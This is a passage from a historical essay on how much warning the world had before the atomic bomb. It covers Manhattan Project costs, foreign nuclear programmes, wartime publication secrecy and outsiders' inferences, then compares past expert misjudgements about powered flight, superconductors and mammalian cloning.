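The Americans may also have chosen the wrong method of separation. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, a novelist argues that another six months' work on centrifuges would have solved the problems with them and produced a bomb by the spring of 1944. Ord agrees that centrifuges could have worked. Small teams perfected them after the war with fairly minor changes and existing engineering techniques, and they proved about fifty times more efficient than the other methods. But Popp and colleagues say that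 economical centrifuges depended on many years of research into materials. Six months therefore seems much too optimistic, and the Americans would still have had to build the plant.

### What money could buy

Ord says some steps needed insight, meaning sudden progress by very talented people, such as the idea of spacing out the uranium in a reactor. Most of the budget went on steps that needed what he calls "grind", meaning steady progress that a government can buy with money and less skilled labour.

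| Expense | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium separation | 60% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 20% |
| Special materials and heavy water | 6% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Aircraft and crew training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |

About two thirds of the money went on construction. Employment peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000 people, nearly one in every thousand Americans. Conditions were bad and workers kept leaving. At Hanford, the contractor hired over 94,000 people to maintain an average workforce of 22,500. Wellerstein estimates that about 500,000 people worked on the project at some point.

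The bomb project was huge for a single weapon but a small part of the American war effort. Spending on it up to August 1945 came to about 0.75% of one year's GDP and less than 1% of American military spending in the war. The United States spent three times as much on tanks.

The scientific work was harder than the cost table suggests. Research took only 8% of the money, but doubling that share would not have bought Groves twice as much insight, because the number of first-rate physicists was fixed and other projects such as radar also needed them. Ord doubts that the implosion bomb would have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky, all immigrants from Europe. Hitler had forced many Jewish scientists out of Europe, which weakened the German programme and strengthened its rivals.

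### The same problem in four other countries

Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all worked on uranium during the war. They had the same basic physics as the Americans, so their programmes show which steps were easy to miss.

| Country | Commitment | Main errors and shortages | First bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Minor from 1939, major from 1942 | Thought mainly of slow-neutron bombs until 1941 | 1945 |
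| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Rejected graphite; judged a bomb too hard to build alone | 1952 |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939 | Lacked pure graphite; used inefficient reactor layouts; never worked out a fast-neutron bomb | None |
| Soviet Union | Small from 1939, cut in 1941, moderate from 1943 | Considered only even mixtures; had very little uranium | 1949 |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941 | Had about 100 researchers and too little uranium | None |

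Walther Bothe measured how strongly graphite absorbed neutrons and concluded that it was unsuitable for a reactor. This is the best-known German error, though it may not have been one. The Germans chose heavy water instead of graphite. Heavy water was so scarce that they depended on one plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe's measurement. Ord follows this account, although he suggests that impurities may explain the result.

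Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, conclude that Bothe was right about the graphite he had. American manufacturers made graphite from very pure petroleum coke, while the Germans used coal, which left more boron, a strong neutron absorber, in theirs. According to EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, a summary of the same research, both countries were using incorrect figures for carbon in 1942. The Americans therefore succeeded with graphite mainly because they had better material.

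The German reactor layout was a clearer mistake. Nearly all the German experiments used layers of uranium and heavy water, and the physicists did not try separate lumps of uranium until February 1945, when they came close to a self-sustaining reaction. Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly and published the result in 1940, but they considered only even mixtures. They concluded that every reactor needed enriched uranium, so building one seemed out of reach. In 1943 spies told them that the British and Americans were using natural uranium. This gave them a reason to look for a better arrangement, and they found almost at once that separate lumps would work better.

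None of these mistakes fully explains why Germany had no bomb. In the middle of 1942, Heisenberg's group in Leipzig and Fermi's in Chicago both built piles that multiplied neutrons, within a month or two of each other. By then the two governments had made opposite decisions. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the German authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. Army Ordnance then reviewed the uranium work and handed it over to a civilian research council.

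Historians disagree about what the Germans understood when they made that decision. Wellerstein thinks they knew a bomb was feasible and sensibly judged it too slow and expensive. He says their estimates of the material required were better than the British ones. Popp and colleagues argue that nobody in Germany had produced anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no proper basis for a decision. Popp and colleagues also point out that Heisenberg had apparently not calculated a critical mass before he heard about Hiroshima. On either account, Germany never began a full bomb programme, so its failure is poor evidence of how hard the bomb was to build.

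Whether Germany could have afforded a bomb depends on whether it used uranium or plutonium. Ord says Germany could have afforded one, because it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project. Popp and colleagues put the V-2 at 2 billion marks, or about $800 million at the 1940 exchange rate. That would have paid for the plutonium plant at Hanford twice over, but not for the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, which cost $1.2 billion. They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach, and that a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if Germany had started a determined project by about mid-1940. But Germany had just defeated France then and saw no need for a bomb.

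### Would the bomb have come as quickly in peacetime?

The technology itself probably did not make it easy to build a bomb so quickly. If it had, one of the later programmes should have been faster, but Wellerstein notes that the three years from 1942 to 1945 are still the shortest time in which any country has built nuclear weapons. Later countries had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work, whereas in 1942 a government could have spent a fortune and got nothing. The Soviet government expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima, but it still needed four years, even with the help of its spies.

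Barak (2023), in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, argues that most of the cost came from haste, because the Americans consistently paid more to save time. He points out that other countries later built bombs for much less. They saved some of that money because they knew what had already worked, so haste doesn't explain the whole difference.

The war also hindered some programmes. It took resources from Soviet research after the German invasion, turned Germany towards weapons it could use sooner, and exposed any large German plant to bombing. The Americans had the same reason to hurry, but they also had spare industrial capacity and factories that no enemy could reach.

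Their reason for hurrying also changed, since they had started out of fear of a German bomb. Makhijani (2025) writes in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken* that they sped up the work in December 1944, when it was clear that Germany had no viable project, so that they could use the bomb before the war ended. Wellerstein thinks a delay of a few more months could easily have meant no bomb before an invasion of Japan or the end of the war.

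The technology might have allowed an even earlier date. Popp and colleagues think that a well-organized programme could have finished the preliminary research in much less than the three years it took. If the Americans had made their major commitment in July 1941, when the MAUD report was ready, and had still taken two years and ten months, they would have had a bomb in May 1944. That date is optimistic, because in 1941 they had only just discovered plutonium and had no reactor.

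Estimates of a peacetime date are much vaguer. Wellerstein says only that without the British intervention an American bomb by the summer of 1945 would have been unlikely. Barak, a computer scientist, thinks that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come "several years" later, and that several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. The Soviet programme offers a rough check. Historians often estimate that spying saved it one or two years, so it might otherwise have needed five or six years after full commitment. At that pace, if a peacetime government had waited for a working reactor and got one around 1945, it would have had a bomb in about 1950 or 1951. A government that saw no urgent need for the weapon could have taken much longer. Even with a bomb in 1950, the world would have had about twelve years of warning after the discovery of fission, nearly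 twice as long as it had.

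## Could people outside the secret projects see the bomb coming?

Outsiders could learn from published papers that a bomb might be possible. A few worked out that someone was probably building one, but hardly anyone could tell that it was nearly ready.

| Conclusion | Evidence open to outsiders | Who reached it |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb is possible | Physics papers and newspapers from 1939 | Physicists in every major country, and many newspaper readers |
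| Someone is building one | Missing physics papers, odd military sites, rumours | Georgy Flerov in 1942, and some German physicists by their own later account |
| It is nearly ready | Nothing reliable | No known outsider, except with the help of spies |

### The secrecy campaign of 1939

Newspapers reported fission almost as soon as physicists heard of it. A Washington reporter happened to attend the conference where Bohr and Fermi announced it, and his paper put the story on its front page two days later. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, describe how the Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez read the news in a newspaper while having his hair cut and left with the haircut half done. On 11 February *Science News Letter* printed what seems to be the first article to connect fission with explosives.

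By March 1939 Szilard could therefore hope to hide only the number of neutrons that each fission releases. The Columbia physicists had just sent their first neutron papers to the *Physical Review* when he and Teller met Fermi in Washington and urged him to hold the papers back. Fermi thought scientists had a duty to publish, but the majority was against him and he agreed to go along with it.

Then they learned that Joliot's group in Paris had reported in *Nature* on 18 March that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released. He also thought that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, because Columbia could read his results without sharing its own.

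On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a friend of Szilard and of Joliot's colleague Halban, cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Blackett and Cockcroft supported the plan in Britain, as did the editor of the *Physical Review* and Tuve's group in Washington. Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cooperate.

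Weart uses the French group's later recollections to reconstruct why they refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he expected useful reactors long before bombs. He also needed to publish first to raise money for reactor research. As far as the French knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the plan, and the French doubted that every laboratory would keep to it.

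A mistaken belief that the news was already out also influenced the French. An American press release of 24 February had reported that Tuve's group had seen neutrons from fission, but his colleagues had found only the few neutrons that appear some seconds after fission, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Around 5 April the French cabled that the plan was "very reasonable but comes too late".

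George Pegram, who headed Columbia's physics department, then decided to publish. According to Szilard in *The Intellectual Migration*, this decision was also based on a mistake. Rabi had assumed that the results had leaked because a physicist in Illinois knew them, but Szilard himself had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

*Nature* printed the French count of neutrons on 22 April, and two governments acted within a week. In Britain, George Thomson warned officials, and on 26 April a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to secure Belgian uranium. In Germany, scientists wrote separately to the education ministry and the War Office. A conference on 29 April decided to obtain all the uranium in the country, and its chairman banned exports of uranium compounds. The French paper may also have helped start Soviet research.

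Weart thinks the campaign came very close to succeeding and that its failure was disastrous. Only the Paris and New York groups were doing this experiment, so silence from both could have delayed the Germans, but probably not for long, because German chemists had discovered fission and could have counted the neutrons themselves. By the end of June 1940 German troops had also occupied Copenhagen and Paris, where some of the private manuscripts would have been.

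For the rest of 1939, anyone who read newspapers could learn that a bomb might be possible. At a physics meeting in late April, Bohr said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. A week later William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of it would blow a hole 100 miles across. In June Siegfried Flügge, who worked at Hahn's institute in Berlin, published a review of the subject predicting an exceedingly violent explosion. Just before the war, C. P. Snow, the novelist who edited the British magazine *Discovery*, argued that there was "no ethical problem" in making the bomb, because every large laboratory would get the same results.

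The publicity led to little serious discussion of what such a weapon would mean. Badash and colleagues conclude that nuclear physicists considered the weapon too distant to be worth much thought, and expected the next generation to build it if anyone did.

### How secrecy became nearly complete in 1940

When war began in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the government's Uranium Committee for a policy on publication, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing. At a committee meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

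Szilard had already withheld his own paper of February 1940, which concluded that a reactor would very likely work, and had persuaded Herbert Anderson to hold back a doctoral thesis that was in proof. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish his measurement of how few neutrons graphite absorbs, Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram persuaded him to withhold it. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that reactors would produce what was later called plutonium.

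On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a report from Berkeley on element 93, the first step in the process Turner had described. Physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, had joined a committee of the National Research Council and was already writing to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send papers on fission to his group before printing them. The group would circulate sensitive papers among a few researchers and publish them later with their original dates, so that the authors kept their credit.

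Breit's scheme was much like the one the French had rejected, but France was now collapsing. Ernest Lawrence told Breit he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. Within a few weeks, Breit's committee controlled everything Americans published on fission. Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the discoverers of plutonium still sent their reports to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war.

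It is hard to say how much the censorship achieved. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's graphite measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because the Germans had rejected graphite. Fermi's figure would have shown them that graphite purer than theirs behaved differently. But they might not have noticed it. Ord points out that countries which needed the published Soviet results on graphite and heavy water apparently overlooked them. The Soviets did not notice the Berkeley report on element 93 until spies drew their attention to plutonium three years later.

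### Who could tell that someone was building a bomb?

The published papers were enough for outsiders to argue that their own governments should start work. In February 1941 the Soviet physicist V. A. Maslov wrote to the defence commissar to urge military research on atomic energy. He relied on recent research, most of it from abroad, to argue that one type of uranium could sustain a chain reaction (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*).

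Georgy Flerov worked out from missing papers that the Americans had already begun work on a bomb. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. While serving in the armed forces in 1942, he looked through foreign journals and found that nobody had cited the discovery. Articles on fission had also disappeared, and he concluded that the work had become secret. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he wrote first to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, and then to Stalin. He warned Stalin that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter.

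In remarks quoted in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, Flerov also complained to Stalin that the main argument against uranium was that success would be too good to be true. Tizard had reportedly raised much the same objection to Szilard's ideas.

Flerov was right, but missing papers are much better evidence of censorship than of a bomb. Breit's committee had stopped the publication of American fission research by the summer of 1940, when the government was paying for only a few experiments. Anyone who concluded then that the Americans were building a bomb would have been about two years early. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, but Flerov wrote his letters in 1942, by which time the American project was growing fast. The disappearance of individual physicists' names would have been weaker evidence, since many physicists had gone to work on radar.

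By early 1942, before Flerov wrote to Stalin, several spies had already told the Soviet government that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb. Ord cites a Soviet estimate that spies eventually supplied about 10,000 typed pages. Much of the most important material came from a few people, above all Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who joined the British project in 1941 and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. Recruiters found that physicists responded better to appeals to the good of the world than to money.

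American officials did not realize how much information they had lost to spies. They investigated more than 1,500 leaks, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). But Aftergood's *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014) quotes the project's internal history, whose writers believed in 1944 that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss to spies.

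German physicists had access to the same journals as Flerov but drew weaker conclusions from them. *Heisenberg's Dresden story* (Wellerstein 2013) reproduces a 1964 letter in which Otto Hahn wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed that people abroad, especially in America, were working on atomic bombs, and had taken the end of publications as a sign that the work was secret. Hahn added that none of them had expected a bomb to be finished during the war.

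Hahn was writing two decades later, and the wartime evidence suggests that the Germans knew very little. In early 1945 German intelligence radioed an agent in the United States, who was secretly working for the FBI, to ask where the Americans were making heavy water and which laboratories used large amounts of uranium. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, points out that the Germans asked nothing about uranium enrichment, and that the large reactors at Hanford used graphite instead of heavy water. Whoever wrote the questions was probably trying to build a reactor and had no idea of the scale of the American project.

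### What the press and a science fiction writer knew

In 1943 the Office of Censorship asked American editors to voluntarily avoid a list of subjects that included atomic energy. Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II* describes how the list itself was revealing. Editors mostly complied, but two striking pieces appeared in March 1944.

Cleve Cartmill's story "Deadline", published in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, described a bomb made from uranium-235. Security agents questioned Cartmill and his editor, John W. Campbell, and learned that the science came from published papers. A careful reader could still learn that much from work printed before the censorship.

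The other was a newspaper article by John Raper, a *Cleveland Press* columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico. Under the headline "Forbidden City", he named Los Alamos, described its guards and fences, and said Robert Oppenheimer was in charge. He reported local guesses that the laboratory was developing chemical weapons, explosives or a ray that stopped aircraft engines. Wellerstein (2013) argues in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* that an alert spy would have found the article very interesting, because Oppenheimer's name suggested theoretical physics. Groves stopped *Time* from following up the story. He also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned Raper was in his sixties.

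Cartmill did not know that anyone was making the weapon he described, and Raper wrote about the laboratory without knowing what it made. Someone who read both and knew Oppenheimer's work could reasonably have guessed that the laboratory was making an atomic weapon. History News Network reports Wellerstein as saying that the Army's work on such a weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington. But rumours about secret weapons were common during the war, and most of the others were false. In August 1944 a German physics magazine printed one about an American uranium bomb that weighed 5 kilograms and could make a hole 40 kilometres in radius. The country and the material were right, but the predicted effect was so absurd that a physicist would have had good reason to ignore it.

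### Who could tell that it was nearly ready?

In July 1944 an aide to Hermann Göring, head of the German air force, asked Werner Heisenberg about a rumour that the Americans would drop an atomic bomb on Dresden within six weeks. According to his 1964 account, Heisenberg answered that this was extremely unlikely, because a bomb would require an enormous industrial effort and he could not imagine that the Americans had already made it. He was right that they had no bomb, since the Trinity test was still a year away, but he was wrong about the industrial effort, because the American factories were already running or under construction.

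After the German surrender, British officials held Heisenberg and nine colleagues at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. When the group heard about Hiroshima, Hahn told the others, "If the Americans have a uranium bomb then you're all second raters". Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. When the others said no, he decided that the weapon had "nothing to do with atoms" and suggested that some dilettante had fooled the American authorities.

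The recordings are imperfect evidence because the German originals are lost, the men may have suspected that someone was listening, and Kurt Diebner, who had led a separate part of the German work, said almost nothing. Still, Wellerstein thinks the news surprised most of them. They had believed their reactor research was well ahead of everyone else's and expected the Allies to want to buy it.

The Germans underestimated American progress because they judged it by their own, and the Americans overestimated German progress for the same reason. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what he knew, they should be dropping bombs in 1943. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no intelligence about Germany to support this date. The Germans had just decided not to attempt a bomb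 during the war.

British intelligence had a better method, which was to follow Heisenberg's movements and look for factories. By the end of 1943 it had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Groves would not rely on this conclusion, because the British had only failed to find a bomb project and had not proved that there was none. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientists following the Allied armies into Europe, reached the same conclusion as the British from captured documents and interviews.

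Only insiders could judge how close the bomb was. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Truman Wasnt the Decider* (2025), which summarizes Wellerstein's research, Harry Truman knew nothing of the project until he became president on 12 April 1945. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had briefed a few members of Congress in 1944, so they knew more than Truman did. Stimson mentioned the project to Truman soon after he took office, and wrote on 24 April to ask for a proper talk about it.

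Stimson and Truman met the next day, with Groves, for at most 45 minutes. Stimson brought a memorandum, quoted in Hamby's *Truman and the Bomb*, that began by predicting a finished weapon "within four months". The Trinity test came less than three months later. Stimson had good reason to be confident because he knew how production was going at the factories. An outsider who had found Oak Ridge on a map would still have needed production figures to make such a forecast.

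### What the secrecy cost

Truman had very little time to learn what he needed to know. Groves gave him 23 pages on the physics, the factories, the plans for using the bomb and the foreign projects. Wellerstein writes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. Wellerstein doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much in one meeting. He also argues that in July Truman still wrongly believed that the target would be purely military.

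Secrecy also left little time to prepare for a world with atomic weapons. Stimson warned Truman that the United States could not expect to remain the only country with the bomb, and that uncontrolled weapons might destroy modern civilization. Few people outside the project could work on that problem, because they did not know it was urgent. Bohr had wanted the Allies to share general information about atomic research to help prevent an arms race. The Soviet government already had much of this information from its spies, so secrecy kept more from American citizens and most of Congress than from their main future rival.

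Secrecy may have helped against Germany, but how much is hard to measure. If the Germans had learned about the factories in 1943, they might have revived their own project, though they had few resources left for it. Secrecy also let the Allies surprise Japan.

After Hiroshima, the United States could no longer hide that a bomb worked, which Ord considers one of the most important secrets of all. A government that put the chance of success at one in four would have to value the bomb at more than four times its cost to justify trying to build it. Hiroshima removed most of that uncertainty, which helps explain why the Soviet Union immediately expanded its bomb project. At Farm Hall, the German physicists worked out roughly how the bomb worked soon after they accepted the news, although they remained confused about parts of it.

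On 12 August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the project. Groves wanted to release the information that would leak out anyway, so that he could clearly separate it from what had to stay secret. Ord says the report would have greatly helped other countries, but mainly confirmed what the Soviets already knew from their spies. However, the first version contained a sentence about a problem that can interfere with a reactor, and the editors cut it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and inferred from the cut that the problem was important.

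## Which other technologies arrived soon after experts thought them remote or impossible?

Experts have also misjudged technologies that were not secret. About two years before his first powered flight, Wilbur Wright thought such flight was decades away. Physicists believed that superconductivity could not occur above a certain temperature until a new material superconducted at three times that temperature. Two leading embryologists called cloning mammals biologically impossible twelve years before Dolly the sheep was born. Nerve agents are a different case, because hardly anyone outside Germany had thought about them before the Allies captured some in 1945.

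### Powered flight

Wilbur's remark comes from a speech he gave on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. In the version on Great Aviation Quotes, a quotation site, he confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years, and said he had avoided predictions ever since. He was recalling this seven years later at a ceremony in his honour, and the story made the achievement look greater.

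Other accounts of Wilbur's prediction give different timescales. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Wilbur predicted that men would fly one day, but not in the brothers' lifetime, while Orville remembered him saying "not within a thousand years". *Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, suggests that Wilbur might have invented the story, misremembered it, or spoken out of frustration. One commenter objected that this was only speculation.

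Wilbur probably did say something of the kind, since all the versions have him despairing in 1901, but it was hardly a considered forecast. In May 1900 he had written to Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised many experimenters, that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*). In September 1901, weeks after the remark, he gave a lecture in Chicago, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, about what men had to learn "before flying can become an everyday sport".

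The brothers had good reason to be discouraged that summer. According to the encyclopedia article *Wright brothers*, they had started out believing that control was the unsolved problem and that others already knew enough about wings and engines. Their 1901 glider showed that they were wrong about wings. With a 22-foot span, it was the largest anyone had tried to fly, but it produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. It also sometimes turned the wrong way when they tried to steer it.

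The Wright brothers' best glide at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, covered 389 feet. Chanute, who was there, told them nobody had ever done better. Wilbur weighed the results against the time and money they had spent and the work that remained, and considered the experiments a failure.

The missing lift had a simple explanation. Experimenters calculated lift as

L = k × S × V² × C,

where S is the area of the wing, V is the speed of the air, and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. The constant k turns these into a force. Its accepted value, which dated from the eighteenth century, was 0.005 in pounds, square feet and miles per hour. The Wrights later found that it should be about 0.0033, so this error alone made the calculated lift half as large again as the real lift. Most of the remaining error came from C. They had taken it from a table by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal, who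 had measured a wing of a different shape.

That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel at home in Dayton, Ohio, from a six-foot wooden box with a fan at one end. They used it to compare the lift and drag of up to 200 miniature wings and learned, among other things, that long, narrow wings work better than short, broad ones. They had spent a whole summer at Kitty Hawk testing one glider, but with the tunnel they could test dozens of shapes within a few weeks. If Wilbur meant what he said about fifty years, he was assuming that progress would stay as slow and expensive as it had been.

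The brothers used the new figures to design their 1902 glider, gave it a movable rudder, and made hundreds of controlled glides. They then built an engine and propellers. On 17 December 1903 they made four powered flights in front of five witnesses, whom they named in a 1908 article reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*. The longest lasted 59 seconds and covered over half a mile through the air, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. It covered only 852 feet along the ground because of a strong headwind.

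### The famous denials of flight

Wilbur Wright said in a 1909 deposition, quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, that people had treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility". Popular lists of failed predictions illustrate this attitude with quotations from eminent men, but some are unreliable.

The best-known example is "Heavier than air flying machines are impossible", attributed to Lord Kelvin, but Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Baron William Thomson Kelvin* classes it as a misquotation with no known source. Kelvin did write, in a letter of 8 December 1896 declining to join the Aeronautical Society, that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He was dismissive, but gave no reason and did not call flight impossible.

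The *New York Times* editorial is genuine and appeared on 9 October 1903, two days after a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac on launch. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019), a column from an American association of aviation enthusiasts, quotes the editorial's reasoning that if a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to fly easily, and a bird with no wings needed ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics might produce a flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial appeared.

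The editorial gave no reason why engineers should be a thousand times slower than evolution, and it reads more like mockery of Langley than a forecast. It also did not represent the whole press. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine article about the same accident, regretted the hostile newspaper comment and praised Langley's years of work.

Simon Newcomb, one of the most famous American astronomers of the time, made a reasoned argument against powered flight in an essay. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) dates the essay to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. Newcomb reprinted it in 1906 in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, which is available in full on Project Gutenberg.

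Newcomb raised several practical difficulties. A flying machine would have to carry a man, who weighs more than any flying bird. It would stay up only because of its speed, which he put at several hundred feet a second, so he could not see how it would land safely. Any engine failure would be fatal. But he thought the most fundamental obstacle was scale. Doubling every dimension of a machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to support twice as much. A watchmaker might build a tiny machine that could carry a button around a room, but larger copies would soon be too heavy to fly.

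The law is correct, but it is much less of an obstacle than Newcomb thought. Lift depends on the square of the speed, so a machine twice as large in every dimension can support itself by flying √2 times as fast, or about 41% faster. At the same lift-to-drag ratio, it also needs about 41% more engine power per pound of weight. Engineers could meet this need with lighter engines, or avoid it by not enlarging every part in proportion, as the Wrights did with a light frame of wood, wire and cloth.

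Newcomb knew of this second way around his law. He wrote that the law applied only to two machines built on the same model, and he conceded that Alexander Graham Bell had suggested avoiding it by, in effect, combining many small machines. Yet he concluded that the case against long-distance flight with known materials was "as complete as it is possible for the demonstration of any physical fact". He thought flight would require a great discovery, such as a substance a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity.

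Newcomb's other objections were weaker still. He had based his speeds on a wing ten feet square. The Wrights used about five times that area, so they could fly at about 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet a second. When he raised the question of landing, they had already landed at the end of every successful glide in 1902. Newcomb's law was a better criticism of Langley's full-size machine, which was largely an enlargement of small steam-powered models that had flown in 1896. Many historians think its structure was too weak.

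Flight came very soon after these denials, but its warning time was long. In 1809 George Cayley, an English landowner, described the essential mechanism, in which a fixed wing provides lift and a separate source of power pushes the aircraft forward. The first working aeroplane flew 94 years later. There was no convincing estimate of feasibility until the Wrights had their wind-tunnel figures at the end of 1901, and few people outside their circle knew about those.

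The aeroplane also continued to surprise outsiders for years after the first flight. In March 1904, Chanute wrote in The Popular Science Monthly only of "dawnings of two possible solutions" to aerial navigation. According to American Heritage, the Wrights could stay up for half an hour by October 1905, but the press and public still did not know it, and the brothers then stopped flying until 1908. Practical aeroplanes therefore already existed when Newcomb reprinted his essay, but he had little chance of seeing one.

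### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists found the first one in 1911, when they discovered that mercury superconducts below 4.2 kelvin, or about −269 °C. By 1973 they had raised the record to about 23 kelvin, an average gain of 0.3 kelvin a year, and then it stopped rising.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how physicists understood the standard theory of superconductivity, published in 1957, to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In this theory, electrons move through the metal in pairs. A passing electron pulls the positively charged atoms slightly towards it, and the distortion attracts a second electron. Heat breaks the pairs up. When the attraction is weak, superconductivity disappears at about

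T = 1.13 × Θ × e^(−1/λ),

where Θ is a temperature that represents how fast the atoms vibrate, and λ measures the strength of the attraction.

For a metal with a Θ of 300 kelvin, T is 12 kelvin if λ is 0.3 and 28 kelvin if λ is 0.4. If λ could reach 0.5, T would be 46 kelvin, so the formula itself does not set a limit of 30 kelvin. Physicists got that limit by also arguing that atoms which responded too strongly to the electrons would rearrange into a different crystal and spoil the effect. The conclusion therefore depended on two premises, that vibrating atoms cause the pairing and that a much stronger attraction is impossible.

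In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, found superconductivity at around 30 kelvin in a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. Most ceramics are insulators, so few physicists had thought to look there, although some oxides were known to superconduct at lower temperatures. A French group had made the same material earlier and measured its conductivity, but had not cooled it far enough to see the effect.

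As Grace points out, the first ceramic was surprising mainly for theoretical reasons, since it superconducted at a temperature not far above the previous record. The large jump came in 1987, when American physicists replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and passed 90 kelvin. At the earlier average rate, going from 23 to 90 kelvin would have taken more than two hundred years. By 1988 related materials had reached about 125 kelvin. Superconductors that work above 77 kelvin can be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier ones needed.

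Most physicists think that something other than vibrating atoms causes the pairing in these ceramics, so the first premise failed. The second was also wrong, because the limit was unsound even for the materials that the theory described. In 2001 Japanese researchers found that magnesium diboride, a simple compound that chemists had known for decades, superconducts at 39 kelvin through the ordinary mechanism. Hydrogen-rich compounds under enormous pressure later superconducted above 200 kelvin in the same way.

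This technology had no warning time in the sense used here, because the material worked before anyone could explain it. Counting from the first ceramic would give less than a year of warning before the jump above 90 kelvin. But the ceramics are brittle and hard to form into wire, so engineers needed many years to make good cables and magnets from them.

### Cloned mammals

Biologists clone an animal by nuclear transfer, replacing the nucleus of an egg with one from a cell of the animal they want to copy. Robert Briggs and Thomas King did this with frog embryos in 1952, and John Gurdon later raised adult frogs using nuclei from the intestines of tadpoles. Mammals are harder to clone because their eggs are much smaller and the embryo has to develop in a womb.

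In 1981 Karl Illmensee and Peter Hoppe reported that they had cloned three mice from embryo cells. James McGrath and Davor Solter, at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, could not repeat the result. They first swapped nuclei between newly fertilized mouse eggs, and nearly all of these developed normally in the dish, which showed that the handling did little harm. When they used nuclei from slightly older embryos, those from the two-cell stage only occasionally supported early development, and those from the four-cell stage onwards failed. McGrath and Solter concluded in *Science* in 1984 that "the cloning of mammals by simple nuclear transfer is biologically impossible".

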